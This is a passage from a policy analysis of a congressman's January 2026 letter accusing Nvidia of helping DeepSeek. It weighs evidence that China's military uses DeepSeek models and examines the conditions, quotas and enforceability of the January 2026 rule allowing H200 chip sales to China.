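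The military has used American models too. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers connected with the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta said the PLA had no permission. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese military intelligence work "very likely" uses models from Meta and OpenAI, as well as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

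Keeping a model's parameters secret makes it harder for China's military to use the model but doesn't prevent it. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). They used distillation, the method that the Select Committee accuses DeepSeek of using, to make smaller models they could run on their own computers. The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models, taken alone, is no better evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA than its use of American models is that Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic does.

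A stronger case would need signs of direct contact, such as a contract, a payment or DeepSeek engineers adapting a model for a military customer. According to the joint House report, people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit several times visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another Chinese developer. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. IANS's summary of the report contains no comparable finding about DeepSeek.

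The main evidence of direct help from DeepSeek is the State Department official's statement, which has since gained some support. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026). *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026) gives the reason as DeepSeek's support for China's military and intelligence operations.

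The committee includes officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, so more than one part of the government apparently found the evidence good enough. But the legal standard is fairly low, requiring reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company is acting against American national security or foreign policy. The committee may also have relied on the same intelligence as the official who spoke to Reuters, in which case its approval is not independent confirmation.

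*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration then held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing. We can therefore infer little from the delay about the quality of the evidence.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law. In December 2025 nine members of Congress asked it to add DeepSeek, the phone maker Xiaomi and the display maker BOE, among others, according to Republic World (2025). The Department of Defense published a new list in June 2026 that includes BOE but not DeepSeek or Xiaomi (*Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026).

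DeepSeek could have helped the PLA and still be absent from this list. To be listed, a company must have ties to the Chinese state, the PLA or its industrial programmes, and must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. The grounds can be broad. The Pentagon listed Alibaba for links to a ministry and to the agency that manages state companies, without mentioning the PLA's use of its Qwen models, so the listing does not establish that Alibaba helped the PLA.

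The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the government did not publish it until October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the stated concern was that federal data might reach China, so the order isn't a finding about military work.

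DeepSeek has not publicly answered the allegation. It did not reply when Reuters asked for comment in October 2025, and neither did China's defence ministry. After the news about the Entity List, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. Mao Ning, another spokesperson, responded similarly to the federal ban. In these replies, neither spokesperson denied that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models or that the company has helped it.

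### Whether the PLA uses Nvidia chips

Evidence of the PLA's interest in Nvidia chips extends beyond DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025, a PLA buyer asked for a server with H20s to run simulations. A year earlier, a unit sought time on a supercomputer from a supplier who could provide Nvidia's A100 chips or the older V100s. Renting would have given the unit access to the chips without buying them directly.

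These requests contradict Jensen Huang's suggestion, which McFaul and Bresnick quote, that China does not need Nvidia chips to build its military. They don't show how many chips the PLA received, and McFaul and Bresnick say their data cannot measure the scale of its use. Many of the documents require Chinese technology instead. Reuters also found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips but could not confirm Cheung's view that the PLA was shifting toward them (Taipei Times, 2025).

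In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s, which it could not lawfully import without a licence, to study electromagnetic and infrared signals with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Sixteen chips are less than 1% of the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3, so the laboratory was clearly not planning to train a model of that size, but they are enough to run or adapt a smaller one. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s.

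"DeepSeek-70B" is almost certainly a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on answers from R1. The laboratory therefore wanted to run a modified American model on American chips. Nvidia's help with V3 could have contributed to that model only indirectly, through R1.

McFaul and Bresnick argue that American chips help the PLA even when it runs its models on Chinese hardware, because companies such as DeepSeek trained those models on American chips. This is the closest link between the PLA and Nvidia's work on V3. If Nvidia's engineers made the training more efficient, and V3 was better or came out sooner as a result, a PLA unit that downloaded V3 or R1 benefited.

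The size of that benefit depends on what the unit would have used otherwise. In early 2025 it could have downloaded Qwen or Llama, and by 2026 the PLA was naming DeepSeek alongside three other Chinese model families for the same project. Any of several models would probably have been good enough for translating documents or drafting medical records. DeepSeek's reasoning models may have given the unit more of an advantage in harder work, such as planning or finding weaknesses in software, but the public evidence for those uses goes no further than tenders.

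## The January 2026 rule allowing H200 sales to China

Seven weeks before Moolenaar's letter, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200s in China. BIS turned the decision into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule excludes military users, and Moolenaar could still hope to influence how strictly BIS would apply that exclusion.

### The announcement of December 8, 2025

Trump announced the decision on Truth Social. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) reports that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, that 25% would go to the US government, and that AMD and Intel could expect the same terms for their chips. Trump excluded Blackwell chips, which American companies were then buying, and their successor, Rubin.

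Officials saw the H200 as a compromise, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Trump had refused to send Blackwell chips to China, but officials thought that sending nothing would help Huawei sell its own chips there. The H200's processing score, as BIS calculates it, is more than six times that of the H20, until then the best chip Nvidia could sell in China. But the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's newest products, according to Asianet Newsable's *White House AI Czar Sounds Alarm on Nvidia as China Rejects H200*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Reuters cited, said Blackwell chips were about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 at training models and five times as fast at running them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January that the H200 was a "suboptimal chip", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash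 over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Trump had also concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). On December 12, four days after the announcement, his AI adviser David Sacks said the plan was to take market share from Huawei by selling China "not the best but lagging chips". Sacks conceded that the Chinese government seemed to have figured out the plan and was rejecting the chips.

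### How the government collects the 25 percent

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges the 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and could ship it straight to China, but BIS's rule offers the easier licence review only for chips exported from the United States, where an American laboratory must test them first.

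Trump imposed this tariff on January 14 through the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026). The proclamation exempts chips for most uses inside the United States, including large data centres, research and startups, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through to other countries. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules out refunds of this tariff. The tariff is a percentage of the chips' value at import, so the government's share of the sale will not be exactly 25% if the Chinese buyer pays a different price.

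A court may strike down the arrangement if someone sues. In a November 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, wrote that it appeared to be an unconstitutional export tax. But the think tank IAPS points out in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the companies paying the tariff have little reason to sue, because the arrangement lets them sell chips they otherwise could not.

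### The chips and the quantity

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS calculates the score as in its earlier rules. Memory bandwidth measures how fast a chip can read and write its memory. The H200 is below both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both, with a score of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000.

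The new policy also covers weaker chips that were already on sale in the United States, such as the H100. But the tariff applies only to two narrow bands of performance, and the think tank CNAS found in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that only the H200 and AMD's MI325X fit them. CNAS expected the government to approve only those two chips because it would collect no tariff on the others.

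Nvidia still needs a licence to sell H200s to China. Until January, BIS was almost certain to refuse one, according to the law firm Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China*. BIS and other agencies now review applications case by case, and may refuse one that meets every condition. The presumption of refusal still applies if the required certifications are missing, or if the chips are for a Chinese company's data centre outside China.

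BIS also made it hard for Nvidia to design new chips for China that fit just inside the rules, as it had with the H800 and the H20. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia's total exports of a model to China also may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so a new chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

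For the H200, the quota is large. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold two million worldwide, about 85% of them to American customers, so China could buy up to

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

That would be enough for about 415 clusters of the size that trained DeepSeek-V3. CNAS estimated that the total, including AMD's chip, would equal nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice the roughly 390,000 it expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The comparison is rough because the 390,000 is an average of two estimates that are far apart. The quota would grow little, because American customers had mostly switched to newer chips.

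### Military users and remote access

Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a "military end use" or a "military end user". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end use as building a product into weapons or other controlled military items, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain them. It defines a military end user as a country's armed forces, national police or government intelligence service, or anyone whose work is intended to support such a use.

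Under these definitions, a PLA hospital could not get H200s, even to treat patients, because it belongs to the armed forces. The Shenyang institute that designs fighters could not get them either. Chinese police forces probably fall under "national police". A private company that sells computers to the PLA is a harder case, because it depends on whether the company's work is intended to support military items in particular. BIS's published list of known military end users is not exhaustive, so exporters have to judge unlisted buyers themselves.

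The confirmation also excludes companies on the Entity List, which did not include DeepSeek. It does not refer to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The omission matters for Tencent, which is on that list. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, names Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the most likely buyers.

A military unit could also rent H200s from a cloud company. It was unclear in early 2026 whether export law covered such remote access, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. BIS dealt with this by restricting remote access in the licence conditions. Nvidia must certify that no military end user or Entity List company will access the chips remotely, and must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries and territories, including Russia and Iran. The list must also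 include users elsewhere whose parent company is based in one of those places.

Cloud companies and their customers also may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees, and they may not give a prohibited user remote access to such a model. On a plain reading, a company under these limits could not publish an open-weight model trained on H200s, since anyone could download the weights.

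But BIS applies these two limits only if the buyer or end user rents out computing power. A lab that bought H200s only for its own research does not seem to be covered. If so, DeepSeek could train a model on its own H200s and publish it, and the PLA could download it, without anyone breaking a certification, as long as DeepSeek had not made the model for a military purpose. DeepSeek also sells online access to its models, and BIS might count that as renting out computing power, because its introduction to the rule mentions running models as well as training them.

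None of the certifications covers technical help, so the new conditions would not apply to Nvidia's engineers advising an approved buyer on how to train models faster, as Moolenaar says they advised DeepSeek.

### An imagined application

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 8,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company that trains its own models and rents out spare capacity. The order would fill 1,000 servers and include about four times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. The table follows the application from the first paperwork to the use of the chips in China.

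| Subject | What the parties must provide | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications and American sales | Nvidia reports the H200's performance, any changes since launch, and the number shipped for use in the United States | BIS, from sales records |
| Quota | Nvidia shows that its exports to China stay within half of its American shipments | BIS, from sales and export records |
| American supply | Nvidia certifies that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert factory capacity from American users | Delayed customers can complain; BIS cannot see the factories' order books |
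| Buyer and purpose | Nvidia confirms that neither is military and that no party is on the Entity List | BIS and other agencies, from public records and intelligence |
| Remote users | The cloud company describes how it screens customers and lists the intended ones; Nvidia passes this to BIS | Agencies can check the names listed; mostly only the cloud company knows who logs in |
| Site security | Nvidia describes how the cloud company will protect the chips | BIS, if it can inspect the site |
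| Performance test | An independent American laboratory confirms the specifications before export | The laboratory, on a sample it chooses |
| Models trained on the chips | Nvidia verifies that the cloud company and its customers will keep to the limits on weights and access | Mostly only the cloud company and its customers |

IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion on 900,000 chips, which implies a price of about $30,000 each. At that price, Nvidia's 8,000 chips would be worth $240 million and the tariff would be $60 million.

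The laboratory test has little to do with military use. In December, a White House official told Reuters that American officials would give the chips a security review while they were in the United States. The final rule leaves the testing to a private laboratory, which only has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia said.

BIS can check the numbers fairly well, but it relies largely on the Chinese buyer to know what happens after delivery. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a transfer of model weights inside China, and notes that the H200 cannot be turned off remotely. McGuire adds that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for the Commerce Department to prove that an exporter knowingly made a false certification. For example, Nvidia could in good faith pass on a customer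 list from the cloud company that is inaccurate.

BIS could refuse further licences to a buyer that broke its promises. IAPS considers this a weak threat, because a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more. It would be stronger against the hypothetical cloud company, which would probably want more than 8,000. BIS could therefore keep some influence by approving sales in small batches, though the rule does not require this. CNAS also suggests requiring chips to report their location. This might reveal that chips had been moved to a military site, but not that a military customer was using them over a network.

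### The case for the sales

The tariff would bring the government little money. IAPS calculates that even the full $6.75 billion is about 0.13% of one year's federal tax revenue. Nvidia stood to gain much more. Jensen Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Nvidia argued that the sales would support well-paid jobs and manufacturing in the United States, as the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported.

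The strategic argument for allowing the sales was that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to pay for Huawei's, and their programmers continue to write software for American hardware. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made the related argument that the American ban had given Beijing the protected market it wanted for Chinese chipmakers.

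If so, Beijing had good reason to protect that market once Washington stopped protecting it. On January 14, the day after BIS released the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs had told agents the H200 could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. CNAS notes that this informal approach lets Beijing admit as many chips as it needs while maintaining demand for Huawei's. China could then use H200s for its most demanding work without becoming dependent on them, though any chips it turns away can't strengthen its army.

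Supporters also cited the vetting of buyers. At a hearing on January 14, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, defended the rule's ban on military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. But in December he had introduced a bill that would give two congressional committees 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for such sales, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, said he appreciated the rule but that its value depended on the willingness to enforce it.

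### Objections in Congress

Democrats mostly opposed the sales outright. Elizabeth Warren and six other senators wrote to Lutnick on December 12 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They pointed out that hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department had reported breaking up a network that smuggled the same chips to China, and had called the chips "integral to modern military applications". The senators asked 12 questions, including how Lutnick would keep the chips from companies linked to China's military and whether he would approve a licence for DeepSeek.

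At the January 14 hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that the administration would choose the right customers. Another Democrat, Jim Costa, said the ban on military use "rings hollow" because of military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology serve military aims. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that the ban would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to enforce.

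CSET's research on PLA contracts supports Costa. Nearly three-quarters of the organizations that had won several AI contracts from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, according to CNAS. Checking who owns a buyer would therefore miss many of the PLA's suppliers.

### Moolenaar's first two letters on the H200

Moolenaar also wrote to Lutnick on December 12, in a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP, and addressed the claim that Huawei had caught up. Officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 about equal to Nvidia's NVL72, a Blackwell system. Moolenaar replied that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips (384 against 72) and that China's total computing power mattered more than the performance of one machine. He added that Huawei's 910C contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea, and that China might be unable to mass-produce it on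 its own.

The argument about quantity is convincing, but Moolenaar exaggerated in calling the H200 "generations beyond" China's own capabilities. According to the reported figures, the H200 does only about 24% more arithmetic per second than a 910C and reads memory 50% faster. The difference is much larger if China cannot make the 910C itself, as Moolenaar suspected. He asked for a briefing by January 15 on the evidence behind the decision, and BIS released the rule on January 13.

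Moolenaar's letter of January 14, also from the Select Committee on the CCP, was friendlier. He praised the condition protecting American customers, which resembles one in a bill called the GAIN AI Act, but doubted that Nvidia could meet it. The H200 uses the same type of memory as Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips, and the three main manufacturers of that memory expected shortages throughout 2026. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Moolenaar concluded that making the rest would take memory from American customers.

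This comparison leaves out the quota. If China could buy only about 850,000 chips, Nvidia could supply most of them from stock and would have to make around 150,000 more. The shortage would still be a problem for those additional chips. McGuire thought BIS would have to block most or all exports if it applied the supply condition faithfully.

Moolenaar told Reuters in December that China would use the chips for its military and surveillance, but neither letter to Lutnick discussed military users or Nvidia's help to DeepSeek. He raised both subjects two weeks later, when he asked for clearer guidance on who may receive the H200.

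## Moolenaar's letter of January 28, 2026 and the replies to it

Moolenaar sent his four-page letter 13 days after the H200 rule took effect. On January 29, Jensen Huang told reporters in Taiwan that Nvidia was still waiting for Beijing to allow imports and had no H200 orders from China, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia H200 China sales await Beijing nod* (2026). Moolenaar could therefore still influence how BIS handled the first applications.

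### The argument in five steps

In the letter, which the Select Committee on the CCP published, Moolenaar reasons from Nvidia's experience with DeepSeek to what he expects from H200 sales:

1. Nvidia gave DeepSeek technical support in good faith, as it would any commercial partner.
2. Nothing public then marked DeepSeek as a military contractor. It was on no US blacklist and looked like the civilian research lab it claimed to be.
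3. The PLA later adopted DeepSeek's models, and Chinese police reportedly did too.
4. So even Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, cannot tell civilian customers in China from military ones. Moolenaar gives two reasons: military-civil fusion "erases the line" between them, and Chinese law compels every organization to cooperate with state intelligence.
5. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that distinction. Commerce must therefore enforce the rule rigorously, "even if such enforcement effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether" (the PRC is the People's Republic of China).

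The argument depends on its first two steps, even though they sound like concessions to Nvidia. If Nvidia had ignored warnings about DeepSeek, Commerce could just demand more care from exporters. Moolenaar's example is more troubling. Nvidia's staff were in contact with DeepSeek for months, so they knew their customer better than an exporter that only ships chips would, and they still did not foresee what the PLA would do with DeepSeek's work.

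Moolenaar is less clear about what DeepSeek turned out to be. He writes that its "true nature" emerged only later, which suggests a military company in disguise. But his evidence is mostly that PLA bodies use its models, which could equally be true of a civilian company with a popular free product. He also repeats the charges in the committee's April 2025 report, which concern user data, censorship, copying and restricted chips rather than work for the PLA. The difference affects the remedy, because good intelligence might expose a disguised military supplier, but no background check on a civilian company can reveal who will download its software two years later.

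He also left out the public allegation that would have helped his case most: the State Department official's claim, reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and would probably continue to do so. If that is true, DeepSeek was more than a civilian lab whose work the PLA happened to use. Moolenaar relied instead on the Jamestown study and the summary of the South China Morning Post's report, neither of which establishes that DeepSeek worked for the PLA.

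### The two requests

Moolenaar made two recommendations and asked Lutnick for a briefing by February 13 on them and on how the department would enforce the H200 rule. It was at least the third briefing on Nvidia's chips that he had requested in about six months. In December, Moolenaar (2025) had asked for one by January 15 on the analysis behind the H200 decision.

His first recommendation was guidance on the rule's end-user restrictions, which exclude military and security bodies. He wanted measures to keep such users from gaining "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek," but did not specify them. The quoted phrase is hard to interpret because, as far as public evidence shows, the PLA got access to DeepSeek's models, while the rule mainly concerns access to chips.

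Second, Moolenaar recommended that OICTS, the Commerce office for foreign information technology, "immediately propose sectoral rulemaking" (rules for particular industries) on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. He named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. He based this request on tests of R1's code by the security company CrowdStrike, so it does not depend on whether Nvidia helped DeepSeek.

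Neither recommendation deals with technical help. In July 2025, Moolenaar had asked Lutnick about pending applications to export services that support AI training. By January 2026 he had an example of such a service from Nvidia's files, but he proposed no rule for it.

Moolenaar wrote that the H200 rule "rightly implements" safeguards and that he remained committed to the administration's AI strategy. This was probably partly tactical. A Republican chairman who disliked the sales could avoid attacking President Trump's decision by asking the Commerce Department to apply its own rule so strictly that few sales would go through.

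### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia replied in a statement that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare", according to The Standard. It added that it would make as little sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology as for the American military to depend on Chinese technology. In the longer version of the statement in 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'*, Nvidia also accused "the Administration's critics" of unintentionally helping foreign competitors. It argued that American companies should compete for "vetted and approved commercial businesses" to protect national security, create jobs and keep the country's lead in AI.

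Nvidia's claim about domestic chips is hard to check because the company did not say which kind of chip it meant. China does not seem to have millions of spare chips in the H200's class, since American estimates put its yearly output of advanced chips in the hundreds of thousands. But the PLA may not need many. The laboratory that wanted Nvidia H100s for signals research asked for 16. Even if Nvidia exaggerated the surplus, Chinese factories could probably supply most of what the PLA has publicly requested.

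Huang had made the point about dependence in July 2025, when he told CNN that "we don't have to worry" about China's military using American chips. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'we don't have to worry'*, he explained that "they simply can't rely on it", presumably because Washington could cut off the supply. He added that China already had plenty of supercomputers. Tom's Hardware objected that Chinese companies were seeking out Nvidia's most powerful chips anyway, including restricted ones.

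That objection concerns companies rather than the army, but some PLA units had also asked for Nvidia chips by name. An army can avoid depending on foreign chips and still buy them when they are the best available.

Moolenaar quoted Huang's remark as one made "even now, despite mounting evidence" of DeepSeek's military ties, but Huang made it in July 2025, six months before the letter and three months before the Jamestown study. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, also wrongly reported that Huang had been talking about the H200, which Nvidia could not then sell to China.

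Nvidia's reply is weak mainly because Nvidia discussed chips in military hands, while Moolenaar's evidence is about models. A PLA hospital can run DeepSeek-V3 on Huawei chips. The Chinese military would then not depend on Nvidia, but it would still be using a model that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips and, by Moolenaar's account, with Nvidia's help. As 3DTested noted, Nvidia did not directly address the allegation of technical assistance.

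The Select Committee on the CCP blurred the same distinction. In its January 29 press release, it wrote that DeepSeek had used Nvidia products that were "then procured by" the PLA, as if the army had acquired the chips. It also wrote on X that "Nvidia technology ends up powering China's military", according to Channels TV's *Nvidia AI Tech 'Powering China's Military'*, a reprint of an AFP news report. A second sentence of the post more accurately described Nvidia's products as supporting an AI model that the PLA used.

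Nvidia and Moolenaar disagree most directly over whether buyers in China can be "vetted". Nvidia defends the sales on the assumption that commercial buyers there can be separated from military ones. Moolenaar says this is impossible, and Nvidia gave no reason in its statement to think otherwise.

### Beijing, the Commerce Department and DeepSeek

Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said China opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology. He hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Liu did not discuss whether the PLA uses DeepSeek's models or what Nvidia had done for the company.

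Reuters got no immediate comment from the Commerce Department or DeepSeek. This means little. Reuters had asked DeepSeek outside business hours in China, and a department that has just received a letter from a congressional chairman will often answer him before it answers reporters, if it answers at all.

### Other lawmakers and outside analysts

AFP attributed the letter to "US lawmakers" and described the committee as a bipartisan body of 23 members. 3DTested's headline attributed the claims to a "US govt agency". Both gave the letter more institutional weight than it had. No Democrat signed it, although the House Select Committee on the CCP had announced its April 2025 report on DeepSeek as a joint release by Moolenaar and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi.

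This was not because Democrats favoured the sales. In December, a group of them had issued a joint statement calling the approval "a colossal economic and national security failure", according to MeriTalk. On January 12, House members wrote to Lutnick to express "alarm and opposition" (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They said years of export controls had left China unable to make the advanced chips its AI industry needs. These Democrats objected to Trump's decision itself, while Moolenaar nominally accepted it and focused on its conditions.

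By December, senior members of both parties were speaking more harshly than Moolenaar had in January. At a hearing on December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called Huang's assurance about China's military a lie. As evidence, she said in *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (Warren, 2026) that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to "Chinese military companies".

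Moolenaar had accused Huang only of "blindness", and that charge is easier to defend than one of lying. On CNN, Huang was predicting how the PLA would behave, and he could have been wrong without lying. Warren did not name the companies. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies includes Alibaba, a large commercial firm, and selling chips to a company on that list doesn't show that the army got them.

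Moolenaar found better support for his charge on December 1, when he and other lawmakers questioned Huang under oath. According to a summary by the Select Committee on the CCP, Huang said he did not know of the Chinese national security laws that compel people to cooperate with the state. Those laws are half of Moolenaar's case for the fourth step, and Huang had been assuring the public about Chinese customers without knowing of them. That evening, the committee quoted Moolenaar calling Huang "very naive" and describing his attitude to espionage as a "national security blindspot". Three days later, Brian Mast, who in January had defended the H200 rule's ban on military users, joined Moolenaar in accusing Huang of "willful blindness".

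In his written testimony to the Senate, Huang described a global compliance team that evaluates potential sales, and said that Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer. But he also wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling." By the committee's account, he accepted a need for strong licensing rules. This brought him closer to Moolenaar's position that an exporter's assurances are not enough, though Huang was talking about smugglers and Moolenaar about buyers who pass every check.

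Some outside analysts reached similar conclusions from other evidence. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argued when the H200 rule came out that Commerce would struggle to prove that an exporter had knowingly made a false certification. In November 2026, he called the lack of enforcement "the real scandal", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*, but he was discussing Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, not DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick, the CSET researchers, came closer to the letter's subject in April, arguing that American chips strengthen the PLA through the models that Chinese companies train on them.

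Gregory Allen, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, had earlier warned Congress in *Written Testimony* that it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms spend. Moolenaar makes a similar comparison in his letter but mostly avoids this mistake by using GPU hours, though he doesn't mention that his figure covers only the final training run.

### What Nvidia could have known, and when

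The second step in Moolenaar's argument, that nothing public tied DeepSeek to the military when Nvidia helped it, depends on when that help took place. Bloomberg reports that the records run to May 2025, about two months after the first report that PLA hospitals were using DeepSeek. Moolenaar's footnote cites a summary of that report from March 27. So toward the end of the period the records cover, Nvidia could have read in the news that the PLA was using the models.

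This weakens the second step less than it might seem to. All the datable events Moolenaar describes, from the training of V3 to the kernel experiment, came before the first report of PLA use. Nobody has published what Nvidia's staff and DeepSeek discussed in April and May, and some of their messages by then may have been about the committee's questions. If Nvidia's engineers were still tuning DeepSeek's training software then, Moolenaar was too generous to Nvidia.

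Even then, a news report about treatment suggestions in army hospitals would hardly have proved that DeepSeek was a military contractor. It could have prompted Nvidia to ask questions, and the records might show whether anyone did.

### How much Nvidia's help mattered

Moolenaar calls the support "standard" when explaining why Nvidia gave it and "extensive" when explaining what it achieved. It could have been both, since a supplier's usual service to an important customer may involve a lot of work. He makes the larger claim that this support "enabled" DeepSeek to reach the level of the leading American models.

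Moolenaar mixes up R1 and V3. He says Nvidia's help improved R1, but his only figure is the number of GPU hours used to train V3. A better V3 would have led to a better R1, but training V3 in fewer GPU hours does not by itself make it more capable.

As a rough upper estimate, Nvidia's help could have shortened V3's pre-training by five to twelve weeks. This assumes that Nvidia supplied the entire method for overlapping communication with computation, which DeepSeek lists among its own contributions. Without that method, pre-training would have taken the 4.5 to 6.7 million GPU hours estimated earlier, or 92 to 136 days instead of 54. The same inefficiency would also have slowed DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and a longer run might have led it to choose a smaller model. Still, the PLA would probably have had a similar model to download by the spring or summer of 2025.

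Moolenaar's argument about the H200 doesn't depend on Nvidia's technical help having been decisive. Nvidia would have been just as unable to predict the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models if it had only sold the company chips. The help matters to the argument because it shows how well Nvidia knew DeepSeek.

### Certified buyers and downloadable models

The fifth step has a larger gap. Moolenaar writes that the H200 rule requires exporters to make "the very determination NVIDIA was unable to make." But under the rule, exporters must determine whether the buyer or user of a chip is military, or intends its work to support military items. On the public evidence, Nvidia could have correctly determined that DeepSeek was a civilian company. It failed instead to foresee that the PLA would download a model that did not yet exist when DeepSeek could last buy H800s without a licence.

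No certification about a buyer can cover that, however strictly BIS enforces it, because an open-weight model is available to everyone. The table applies four possible rules to the H800s used to train V3, assuming that DeepSeek was not secretly working for the PLA.

| Rule | What DeepSeek could have done | Could the PLA have downloaded V3? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict certification that the buyer is not military | Bought the chips and trained V3 as before | Yes |
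| Ban on technical help from Nvidia | Trained V3, perhaps some weeks later | Yes, after the delay |
| Ban on publishing any model trained on the chips | Trained V3 and kept it private, or trained it on other chips | Not if the ban held |
| Ban on all sales to China | Used older stock, Chinese chips or chips rented abroad | Perhaps a later or weaker version |

The DeepSeek case therefore doesn't support the remedy Moolenaar names first. It could support a wider ban on chip sales, which would make such models harder for any Chinese company to train. His willingness to see H200 exports stop altogether suggests he would accept such a ban. The case could equally support the view that certification doesn't address the problem, since the PLA can also download models from other Chinese developers and from Meta. A wider ban would slow the development of Chinese models but wouldn't affect American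 ones.

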